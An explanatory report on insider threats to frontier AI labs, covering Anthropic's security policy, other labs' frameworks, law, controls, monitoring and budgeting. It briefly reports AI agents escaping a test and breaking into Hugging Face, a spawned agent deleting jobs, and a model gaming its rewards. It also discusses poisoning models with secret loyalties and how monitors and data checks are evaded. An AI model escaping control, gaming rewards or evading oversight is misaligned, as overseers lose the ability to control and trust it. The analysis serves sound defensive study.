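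Anthropic expects this to require strong internal controls or monitoring of employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". A developer would also have to consider that staff often use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and that an insider might modify a model without permission. The recommendation therefore covers tampering, unlike the ASL-3 standard for weights.

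Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December. It keeps this recommendation and defines the threshold more precisely. Anthropic will consider automated research to have arrived if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

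Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. It makes firmer promises for two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument of the kind recommended. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will meet the same standard. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless competitors, which is probably when a thief would have the most buyers.

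Anthropic's plan for automated research includes a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The company intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. They approve each risk report and decide whether its assessment is adequate. Under the recommendation, the chief executive is also a possible threat. Banks would call this a failure to segregate duties. There are some checks, since the board and a separate trust receive each report and staff can report violations anonymously to more than one person.

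At least 200 employees must also see each report in full. Before July, all staff with regular clearance could see it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the contents were too sensitive to share that widely in a fast-growing company. This protection against insiders also reduced the number of colleagues who could spot a misleading claim.

*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, November 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that was the part on automated research, the recommendation about chief executives now applies to existing models.

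### What Anthropic says it still cannot stop

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The February edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) keeps sophisticated insiders out of scope, with the same definition, but gives a different reason. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that its models did not yet warrant protection against them, but it now wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The new reason is more worrying because it means the company could not immediately add the protection if its models became more dangerous.

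The exclusion remained in August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. Anthropic is well placed to know about its own defences, but it can know much less about its competitors'.

The August report also showed that Anthropic was far from monitoring everything. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but cannot confirm it, because there is no record to check. An employee who wanted to misuse an agent could have exploited the same gap in logging.

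Anthropic has said less about tampering by people than about theft. Its February report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 covered harm that the model might cause by itself and excluded threats that involve intentional harm by humans. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This category covers a model that someone has corrupted on purpose, for example by poisoning its data, and so would include a secret loyalty. The discussion takes up at most about one of the report's 186 pages.

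Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose a hacker or an engineer who had swapped in a doctored model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, and the signatures have so far revealed one harmless fault. Like the signed checkpoints that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, the prototype cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the approved weights.

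Anthropic has also stopped a routine check that might have helped with poisoned training data. The company had been reviewing a sample of its post-training data and rewards for glaring conflicts with its published principles for the model's behaviour. It stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun also found nothing.

Those clean results are only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose an employee had planted 300 bad examples and the check covered a random 1 per cent of the dataset. The sample would include at least one bad example about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but the check would still miss the tampering if the sampled examples looked harmless.

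### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after it changed the footnote. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly lowering the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision".

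Whether the change was minor depends on how many people can reach systems that process weights, and Anthropic had not published a number. Greenblatt suspected that a large share of the technical staff could have this access. He also doubted that a company could protect itself well against criminal hackers without also protecting itself against these employees, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

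That second objection is hard to answer because an outsider with a stolen login has the same access that puts an employee outside the standard.

Anthropic could reply that some controls, such as a physical security key that only the employee has, stop a hacker but not the employee. But once a hacker controls the employee's computer, the two threats look much the same.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the revised policy:

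1. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. It runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved it, an espionage team there would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners.

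The disagreement is partly about whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. A technician who maintains the machines arguably has persistent access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 does not cover the technician if they are an insider, but it does if they work for an espionage team at another company. Which category applies is unclear from the footnote, although Anthropic required itself to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

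Habryka's argument shows that the promise was broader than Anthropic could easily keep, but not that anyone at a cloud provider could have taken the weights. Whether someone could have depends on encryption and hardware protections that neither side described in public. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic and would risk a great deal by stealing from it, though a single dishonest technician would not have to weigh those risks.

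### What the other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published similar frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each edition.

| Framework | Insiders | Theft or tampering | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Defined; those with access to weight systems are outside current protections | Theft now; tampering in the industry recommendations | ASL-3 now; recommends roughly SL4 for more dangerous models |
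| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not defined | Mainly theft | Its own "High" standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not defined; implied at SL3 and above | Mainly theft | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not defined; limits access to a small team | Hacking and theft | None named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not defined | Theft | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" |

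Google DeepMind's framework has much the same effect as Anthropic's footnote. For models that could help with biological weapons, it recommends SL2, which requires no protection against a company's own staff. Google DeepMind has attracted less criticism for this, probably because readers have to look up RAND's definitions to notice it.

Taken literally, xAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's, because it covers motivated non-state actors, which include employees with a grudge. But xAI has published little that would let others check whether it could stop such an employee. A company that carefully defines what its promise excludes can look worse than one that makes a broad promise, even if the more careful company has better security.

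### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get read or write access to unreleased weights. It also counts AI models as a possible insider threat, since a model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage the developer's work.

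Developers must meet the underlying duty whether or not they sign the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. Under the code, a developer could not easily justify leaving insiders out of its security goal, but it still has wide discretion over how capable an insider it must be able to stop.

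California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers theft and tampering by both insiders and outsiders, which is broader than most of the companies' own promises. However, the law sets no minimum security standard, and a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

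Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so a dispute over the policy's wording would not automatically become a legal one.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft would therefore not have to report it under that definition unless it had already caused death or injury.

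New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's July 2026 law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find out whether a company enforces its rules on access, which nobody can learn from a published framework. How useful the audits are against insider threats will depend on whether auditors test the controls that apply to staff or only read documents about them.

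### Evidence that only regulators would see

A developer has good reasons to withhold some details of its defences against insiders. An employee who knew the limit on outgoing data could stay just below it, much as Leonid Smirnov kept his uranium thefts small enough for the accountants to ignore. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten main security controls in its August risk report, without saying which six. Anthropic also withheld the known weaknesses in its monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data.

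People outside the company must then trust its summary. A regulator could instead ask for the evidence in confidence, including how many people can copy the weights, how often the company refuses requests for access, and whether a tester posing as a dishonest employee managed to take a file. This evidence would help the regulator compare developers and would be far more informative than a label such as ASL-3.

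California already has a limited channel of this kind. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. But developers choose how to assess this risk, and they need not include much about their staff.

Independent reviewers are another option. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review covered misaligned AI but not the security of the weights.

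Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed giving evaluators deeper access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's. It would also require risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could see whether staff follow the rules on access, although none of Amodei's five principles is specifically about insiders. The evaluators would also be insiders, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them.

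Giving evidence to a regulator creates a similar problem. A regulator with records of every developer's security weaknesses would be as attractive to hackers as the Office of Personnel Management's background-check records were. It might do better to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices and keep only its own conclusions.

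## Which controls work, and what do they cost?

Some controls work only against outsiders. One is the hardware security key, a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who already has one, but it does protect against phishing. The key responds only to the company's real login page, so a hacker's imitation page collects nothing useful. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017.

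Vetting and staff monitoring mainly protect against insiders. Other controls work against both insiders and outsiders, which makes them attractive to a security chief who does not know which attacker to expect.

### Anthropic's ten controls

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its model weights. Its August report lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic does not sort them by attacker, but they divide roughly like this:

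| Control | What it does | Works against | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Caps how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Both | Compressing the file or copying it slowly |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Both | Collusion or careless approval |
| Approved software only | Blocks any other program on employees' devices | Mostly outsiders | Misusing an approved program |
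| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Outsiders | Owning a key |
| Approved devices only | Keeps other devices out of systems that hold weights | Mostly outsiders | Using a work laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone saving weights outside the company's storage | Both | Permission to change the rule |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Mostly outsiders | Logging in again |
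| Separated networks | Wall off sensitive systems from the rest | Both | A job on the sensitive side |
| Central monitoring | Searches combined logs for unusual patterns | Both | Behaving normally |
| Approved locations only | Rejects sensitive operations from other networks | Mostly outsiders | Working from the office |

Five of the ten controls mostly stop outsiders, five work against both groups, and none works only against insiders. The list is probably incomplete, since Anthropic has also signed the EU code that calls for background checks.

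Some controls could go in either group. Requiring users to log in again every hour mainly defends against hackers who have stolen a session, but it might also have stopped Joshua Schulte, who regained his CIA privileges through an administrator session that his managers had missed.

The list also helps explain why Anthropic does not promise to stop insiders who can reach the weights. Half of the controls check a person's identity, device and location, and an insider with access passes all of those checks. That leaves only a few obstacles, chiefly two-person approval, limits on moving data, and monitoring.

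### Fewer people, and two at a time

A developer can protect its weights against both insiders and outsiders by letting fewer people reach them. Standing access lets an engineer open the relevant systems at any time, while temporary access must be requested for a particular job and then expires. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The benefit can fade as managers grant exceptions and forget to remove them.

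Temporary access works best with two-person approval. The engineer says which files they need and why, and the system issues credentials only after a second authorised person agrees.

Suppose 20 people can approve one another's requests, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one turns is about 2 per cent. The 20 people form 190 possible pairs, so the chance that at least two turn is about 190 in a million, or 0.02 per cent. If a thief always needed a dishonest partner, the rule would cut the risk about a hundredfold. (The benefit would be smaller if one recruiter bribed both people.)

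In practice, a thief may need only an inattentive approver. If approvers accept 95 per cent of requests without reading them, a lone thief will succeed at least 95 per cent of the time.

Anthropic has seen this kind of inattention among its staff, who approve many of the commands that its programming tool, Claude Code, runs. Anthropic reported that their reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly all commands are harmless. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without approval. People might take more care over a colleague's request for model weights, but they would also get used to honest requests.

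A company can keep approvers alert by limiting the number of requests and occasionally submitting a fake one that they should refuse. Approvers should not report to the person making the request, as they did in Mesa County. They should also check the request on a separate system, since all of Bybit's approvers trusted the same doctored web page.

Two-person approval takes little staff time if requests are rare. Sixty requests a day, each taking ten minutes of the requester's time and two of the approver's, would add up to 12 hours of work a day, or about one and a half full-time engineers. Approval costs more when a training run fails at night and the repair has to wait because nobody is awake to approve it.

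### Keeping data inside

Under a cap of one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about six months. A thief could cut that to less than seven weeks by compressing the model to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. The company therefore needs an alarm for small, steady transfers as well as a cap.

The cap also has to allow for the text sent to customers, which for a busy developer might be a trillion tokens a day. That is about four terabytes, twice the size of this model, so a single cap for the whole company would be useless. Each small group of machines needs its own cap, and nobody who can copy the weights should be able to raise it. These caps will not stop a technician from carrying a disk out of the data centre.

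Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. A stricter option is to run the most sensitive work on networks with no internet connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell, but it gave no figure. It had put less effort into the physical security such a network would need. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

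Isolation is much better at keeping hackers out than at controlling insiders, as the Snowden and Schulte cases showed. Confidential computing could reduce the number of insiders who can read the weights. The chip decrypts them only within a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among AI security priorities. It would be particularly useful against cloud providers' technicians, whom the developer cannot vet.

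### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Schulte deleted logs to hide what he had done. A tamper-evident log makes this kind of deletion obvious:

1. The system records an action, such as an engineer opening a checkpoint.
2. It calculates a hash of the new entry combined with the hash of the previous entry.
3. It sends the latest hash to a machine that the engineers do not control.

If someone changes or deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The outside machine should also keep copies of the entries, because the hashes show only that something has changed.

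Logs mostly help after the event. Google's network records let investigators reconstruct Linwei Ding's uploads, but only 19 months after they began. Logs also miss any activity the company has not set them up to record.

The evidence for all these controls comes mainly from cases in which they were missing. Congressional investigators thought simple measures would have greatly reduced Snowden's theft, which is plausible, but they already knew which methods he had used. Nobody has published a trial comparing AI developers with and without these controls, and successful prevention rarely makes the news.

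### Controls on training and evaluations

Limiting access to the weights does little about employees whose job is to change them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes three levels of protection against a secret loyalty:

- **Audits only:** the company tests the finished model's behaviour and examines its internal workings.
- **Audits and control of deployment:** the company also prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model or its prompt. Signed checkpoints help with this, as long as no single person controls the signing key.
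- **Audits, control of deployment and data records:** the company also keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the model trains on.

Forethought suspects that frontier developers now rely only on audits. If so, an attacker may not need to poison any data, because it would be easier to swap in a doctored, unaudited model.

A good data record shows where each example came from, who wrote it, who approved it and when the model trained on it. If the company finds one planted example, it can look up everything else the same person contributed and return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on any of it. Anthropic made a similar repair for an ordinary fault in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. It would have lost far more work if it had needed to go back three months.

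Forethought warns that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to design innocent-looking examples that instil a hidden behaviour. It suggests adding checks on data that staff or models create during training, and limiting who knows how the filters and audits work so that an insider cannot keep adjusting poisoned data until it passes. The drawback of this secrecy is that fewer colleagues can spot a weak filter or a dishonest auditor.

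Segregation of duties works much as it does in a bank. Whoever writes training examples should not approve them, and whoever trains a model should not decide whether it has passed its safety tests. But the people who approve the work still have to act on what they find. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. It required new certification for every task it fixed, but its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use too long. A dishonest task writer could exploit the same habit.

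An outside team can rerun evaluations, but it should first check the model's hash to confirm it has the version the company plans to release. Suppose an employee has hidden a dangerous result by marking five of 200 answers wrongly. If the team repeats 40 random tasks, it has about a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, and a single disagreement would look like an honest difference of opinion. Repeating all 200 is safer. The team should also add its own tests, because repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test would only have reproduced the false result.

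Banerjee and Aarne consider data audits, model audits and infrastructure security all significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will fix this.

### Vetting and nationality

Vetting can cover a person's identity, references, criminal record, debts and conflicts of interest. Gekker and colleagues recommend that employers and governments vet people jointly, which could find more because a private employer cannot see governments' intelligence records. But personnel vetting is not among the ten priorities that their experts scored as most important. Vetting also has to cover people who aren't employees, such as the 50,000 workers whom outside vendors had vetted for Anthropic.

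Nationality is an unreliable way to screen for insider threats. Hanssen, Montes, Snowden and Schulte were all Americans, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped none of them. Nationality can still matter, since foreign governments do put pressure on people through relatives at home, and Ding is a Chinese citizen.

Such a ban would also exclude many of the top researchers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. American law generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, with exceptions for some government work.

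Suspicion can drive people away even when no rule excludes them. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities after a federal campaign against Chinese espionage. They reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Respondents may have been more worried than average, but even half those rates would be serious. A company can treat people more fairly by applying the same checks to everyone with the same access and by offering help to any employee whose family comes under pressure.

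### The false-alarm problem

Monitoring, like the polygraph, has to find a handful of guilty people among many innocent ones. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of them malicious, and its monitoring system flags 90 per cent of malicious staff and 1 per cent of innocent staff.

- **True alarms:** 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- **False alarms:** 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20
- **Share of flagged people who are guilty:** 1.8 ÷ 21.8 ≈ 8 per cent

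About 11 of every 12 people flagged are innocent, even though this detector is probably better than any real one. If it reassesses staff every month and its errors are random, it will flag about 11 per cent of the innocent staff at least once in a year. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

If investigators apply a second test of the same accuracy to the 22 or so people flagged, it will flag on average about 1.6 guilty people and 0.2 innocent ones, so almost nine in ten of those flagged twice will be guilty. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Software that monitors login times and software that monitors downloads might both flag an engineer who works through the night before a launch.

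Monitoring works better when it targets rare actions instead of suspicious people. Hardly anyone has a good reason to send two terabytes out of the company, and nobody needs to open a decoy file for their work, so alarms for these actions will seldom flag an innocent person. Neither alarm would have caught Ana Montes, who looked only at material that her job covered.

Anthropic hopes AI can do much of the searching, and has set a target date of 1 January 2027 for its "eyes on everything" logging plan. Its existing monitoring of AI agents gives some idea of the workload. According to Anthropic, an AI supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week in February. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the remaining cases, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

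The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. But Anthropic had not tested the software that removed false alarms, which could have removed some real alarms too. A METR staff member later spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to ai.rud.is.

Limited coverage also weakens monitoring. In August Anthropic was examining only 0.2 per cent of one broad category of internal traffic. If someone had made 100 improper requests in that category, the monitor would have had about an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one.

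### Slower research and lost trust

Anthropic's security drive gives a rough idea of what these controls cost. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training work and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers would cost about $19 million. The delay to research and products may well have cost more, but Anthropic has not published an estimate.

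Monitoring can also make staff behave worse. In experiments described in 2022, the management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues found that people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. Cheating on a small task is much less serious than stealing a model, so this is only weak evidence about serious insiders. There is better evidence that false accusations do damage, as they did in James Angleton's mole hunt.

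Staff who fear or distrust management may also stop reporting problems, and the developer could then lose one of its better ways of catching insiders. In the CERT study of bank fraud, colleagues and customers uncovered far more of the frauds than software did.

Whistleblowers are particularly hard to distinguish from thieves, because both may copy internal documents and talk to outsiders, and monitoring cannot reliably reveal their motives.

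### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge these cases from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

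OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI also said that each had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

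Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a very different account:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job and that he tried to follow policies that were still changing.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. OpenAI allegedly said that Balesni had talked too much to outside safety groups, and implied a leak of company secrets. Balesni denies leaking any and describes removing sensitive details and checking with managers before sharing material.
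- **Wang** says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three also deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished safety work or enforced reasonable rules. It may have done some of both, since someone can share information for good reasons and still break a rule.

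Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some problems remain. Its remaining staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong, so they may avoid legitimate contact with outside evaluators to be safe. If Wang's account of her email access is right, OpenAI had also failed at the basic task of removing access an employee no longer needed.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to using outside evaluators. A company could also give written reasons for any dismissal over information handling and have someone outside the employee's chain of command review the evidence. Some evidence would have to stay confidential, but the reviewer could still tell staff whether the employee had broken an existing rule.

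The law only partly protects whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply to staff who exposed the lie. SB 53 now includes such a ban, but a lie is harder to prove when the framework is vague.

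### Who checks the executives and the security chief?

Each of these controls has someone who can switch it off. A chief executive can demand an exception. A security chief may be able to change access rules, raise the cap on outgoing data and suppress an alarm. Robert Hanssen used the FBI's files to check whether anyone suspected him, and a member of a developer's monitoring team could do the same with the developer's files.

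It would help to enforce access rules without exceptions, even for executives, because few of them need to copy the weights. Internal auditors can watch the security team and keep a copy of the logs that the team cannot alter. But a company needs some way to override a control that breaks in an emergency, and an executive could invent an emergency. Automatic alerts could inform the board of every override. The alerts would not stop the first misuse, and an employee who refused to approve an override would still be defying their boss.

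A board can overrule a chief executive. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, identifies the points at which Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto major advances as some of the policy's most important commitments. It nevertheless finds little in the company's plans that is likely to bind the company. Boards also depend on executives for much of their information and can find it hard to use their power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

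Outside auditors do not need the chief executive's approval to keep their jobs, but they may want the company's business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked ways of auditing AI companies seventh in importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.

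Evaluators who work inside the company would see more than a visiting auditor would. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund them, what access to give them and how to protect their independence. The funding matters because an evaluator the chief executive can replace has a reason to be lenient.

Auditors can also check whether a model is secretly loyal to particular people. Forethought points out that few people or organisations could plant such a loyalty, mainly senior employees and capable states, so auditors might be able to test for loyalty to most of them by name. Knowing the name raised the success rate of Lamerton and Roger's best technique to 17 per cent on one model, and twenty independent attempts at that rate would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts may all miss the same thing, and models with no planted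 loyalty sometimes appeared to have one. The names tested would have to include the chief executive and the security chief, so the board should choose the auditors and receive the results directly.

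## How should the effort be divided?

Once a developer knows what each control does, it can compare controls by how much expected loss each one removes per dollar. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $50 million a year.

A company gets the most from a fixed security budget when the last dollar spent on each threat reduces expected loss by the same amount. Suppose the last dollar spent against outsiders removed $5 of expected loss and the last dollar spent against insiders removed $3. The company could cut expected loss by another $2 by moving a dollar from insider to outsider defences. Each further move would gain less, because companies tend to buy the most effective defences first, and moving money would stop helping once the two figures were equal.

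Under this rule, a bigger threat does not always call for a bigger budget, because the company may already have bought the cheap defences against it and the remaining ones may add little protection.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has four quantities:

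- **λ** is the loss if a breach happens.
- **t** is the probability that someone attacks.
- **v** is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- **z** is the extra amount the company spends.

Spending z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). The expected net gain is therefore [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z. It is largest when one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by one dollar.

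That point depends on the shape of S. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, without security spending, every attack succeeds and the expected loss is $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. The company should then spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. For two broad families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/e) of the loss expected without security spending.

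That figure is not a general ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built curves that meet all of the model's conditions but justify spending almost 50 per cent. With one condition slightly relaxed, the figure approaches 100 per cent. These curves are based on threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed price. Some insider risks roughly fit that description, since an employee who loses access to the weights can no longer copy them with their own account. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's curves matched any real case.

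Gordon and Loeb's other main finding is that protecting the most vulnerable information is not always the best use of money. If a secret can leak in dozens of ways, closing a few of them hardly helps. A developer's research methods may be like this, because many people know them and can pass them on in conversation. Extra money might do more good protecting the weights, even if they are already more secure.

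The model leaves out several things that matter to an AI developer. It covers a single threat over one period and excludes catastrophic losses, which a company would reasonably spend more to prevent than the expected loss alone would justify. It also omits controls that protect several assets at once. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending cannot change how likely an attack is, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a company worried about its own staff can lower that likelihood by restricting their access.

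The original model includes only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a follow-up, adds the harm to everyone else. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the cost would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considered only its own losses would spend too little on security. Including harm to others affects how much to spend in total more than how to divide it, unless insiders and outsiders differ in how much of this harm they cause.

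Real attackers also react to defences. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who pays for each attempt and decides how many to make. As the defences improve, this attacker first tries harder, then cuts back and finally gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "price of deterrence". If a successful break-in is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker gives up once each attempt has less than about a 10 per cent chance of working. If it is worth a thousand times the cost, the chance has to fall to about 0.1 per cent. A developer may therefore be able to deter a criminal gang but not a state that badly wants the weights. In general, the best defence budget is well above what Gordon and Loeb's model suggests.

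### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a developer has $20 million a year to divide. With no protection, an outsider has a 20 per cent chance of stealing its weights in a given year and an insider has a 5 per cent chance. Either theft would cost $1 billion.

Spending x million dollars on the outsider threat multiplies the outsider's chance by e^(−0.1x), while spending it on the insider threat multiplies the insider's chance by e^(−0.3x). Each million therefore removes about 10 per cent of the remaining outsider risk if spent on outsiders, or about 26 per cent of the remaining insider risk if spent on insiders. All these numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the rule works.

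*Investing in Cybersecurity* suggests allocating $1 million at a time to wherever it saves the most. The first million would cut the outsider's chance of success by 1.9 percentage points or the insider's by 1.3, so it goes to defending against outsiders, as do the next three. A fifth million spent on outsider defenses would cut the outsider's chance by slightly less than 1.3 points, so it goes to defending against insiders. Continuing this way puts $16 million into outsider defenses and $4 million into insider defenses.

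Splitting the money more finely gives $15.7 million and $4.3 million. At that point one more million would save about $4 million of expected loss on either side:

- **Outsiders:** 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1 × 15.7) × $1 billion ≈ $4 million
- **Insiders:** 0.05 × 0.3 × e^(−0.3 × 4.3) × $1 billion ≈ $4 million

Spending a million dollars to save four million is worthwhile, so the developer should also ask for a larger budget. On these assumptions, it should spend up to about $39 million, or 16 per cent of the $250 million it would expect to lose each year without protection.

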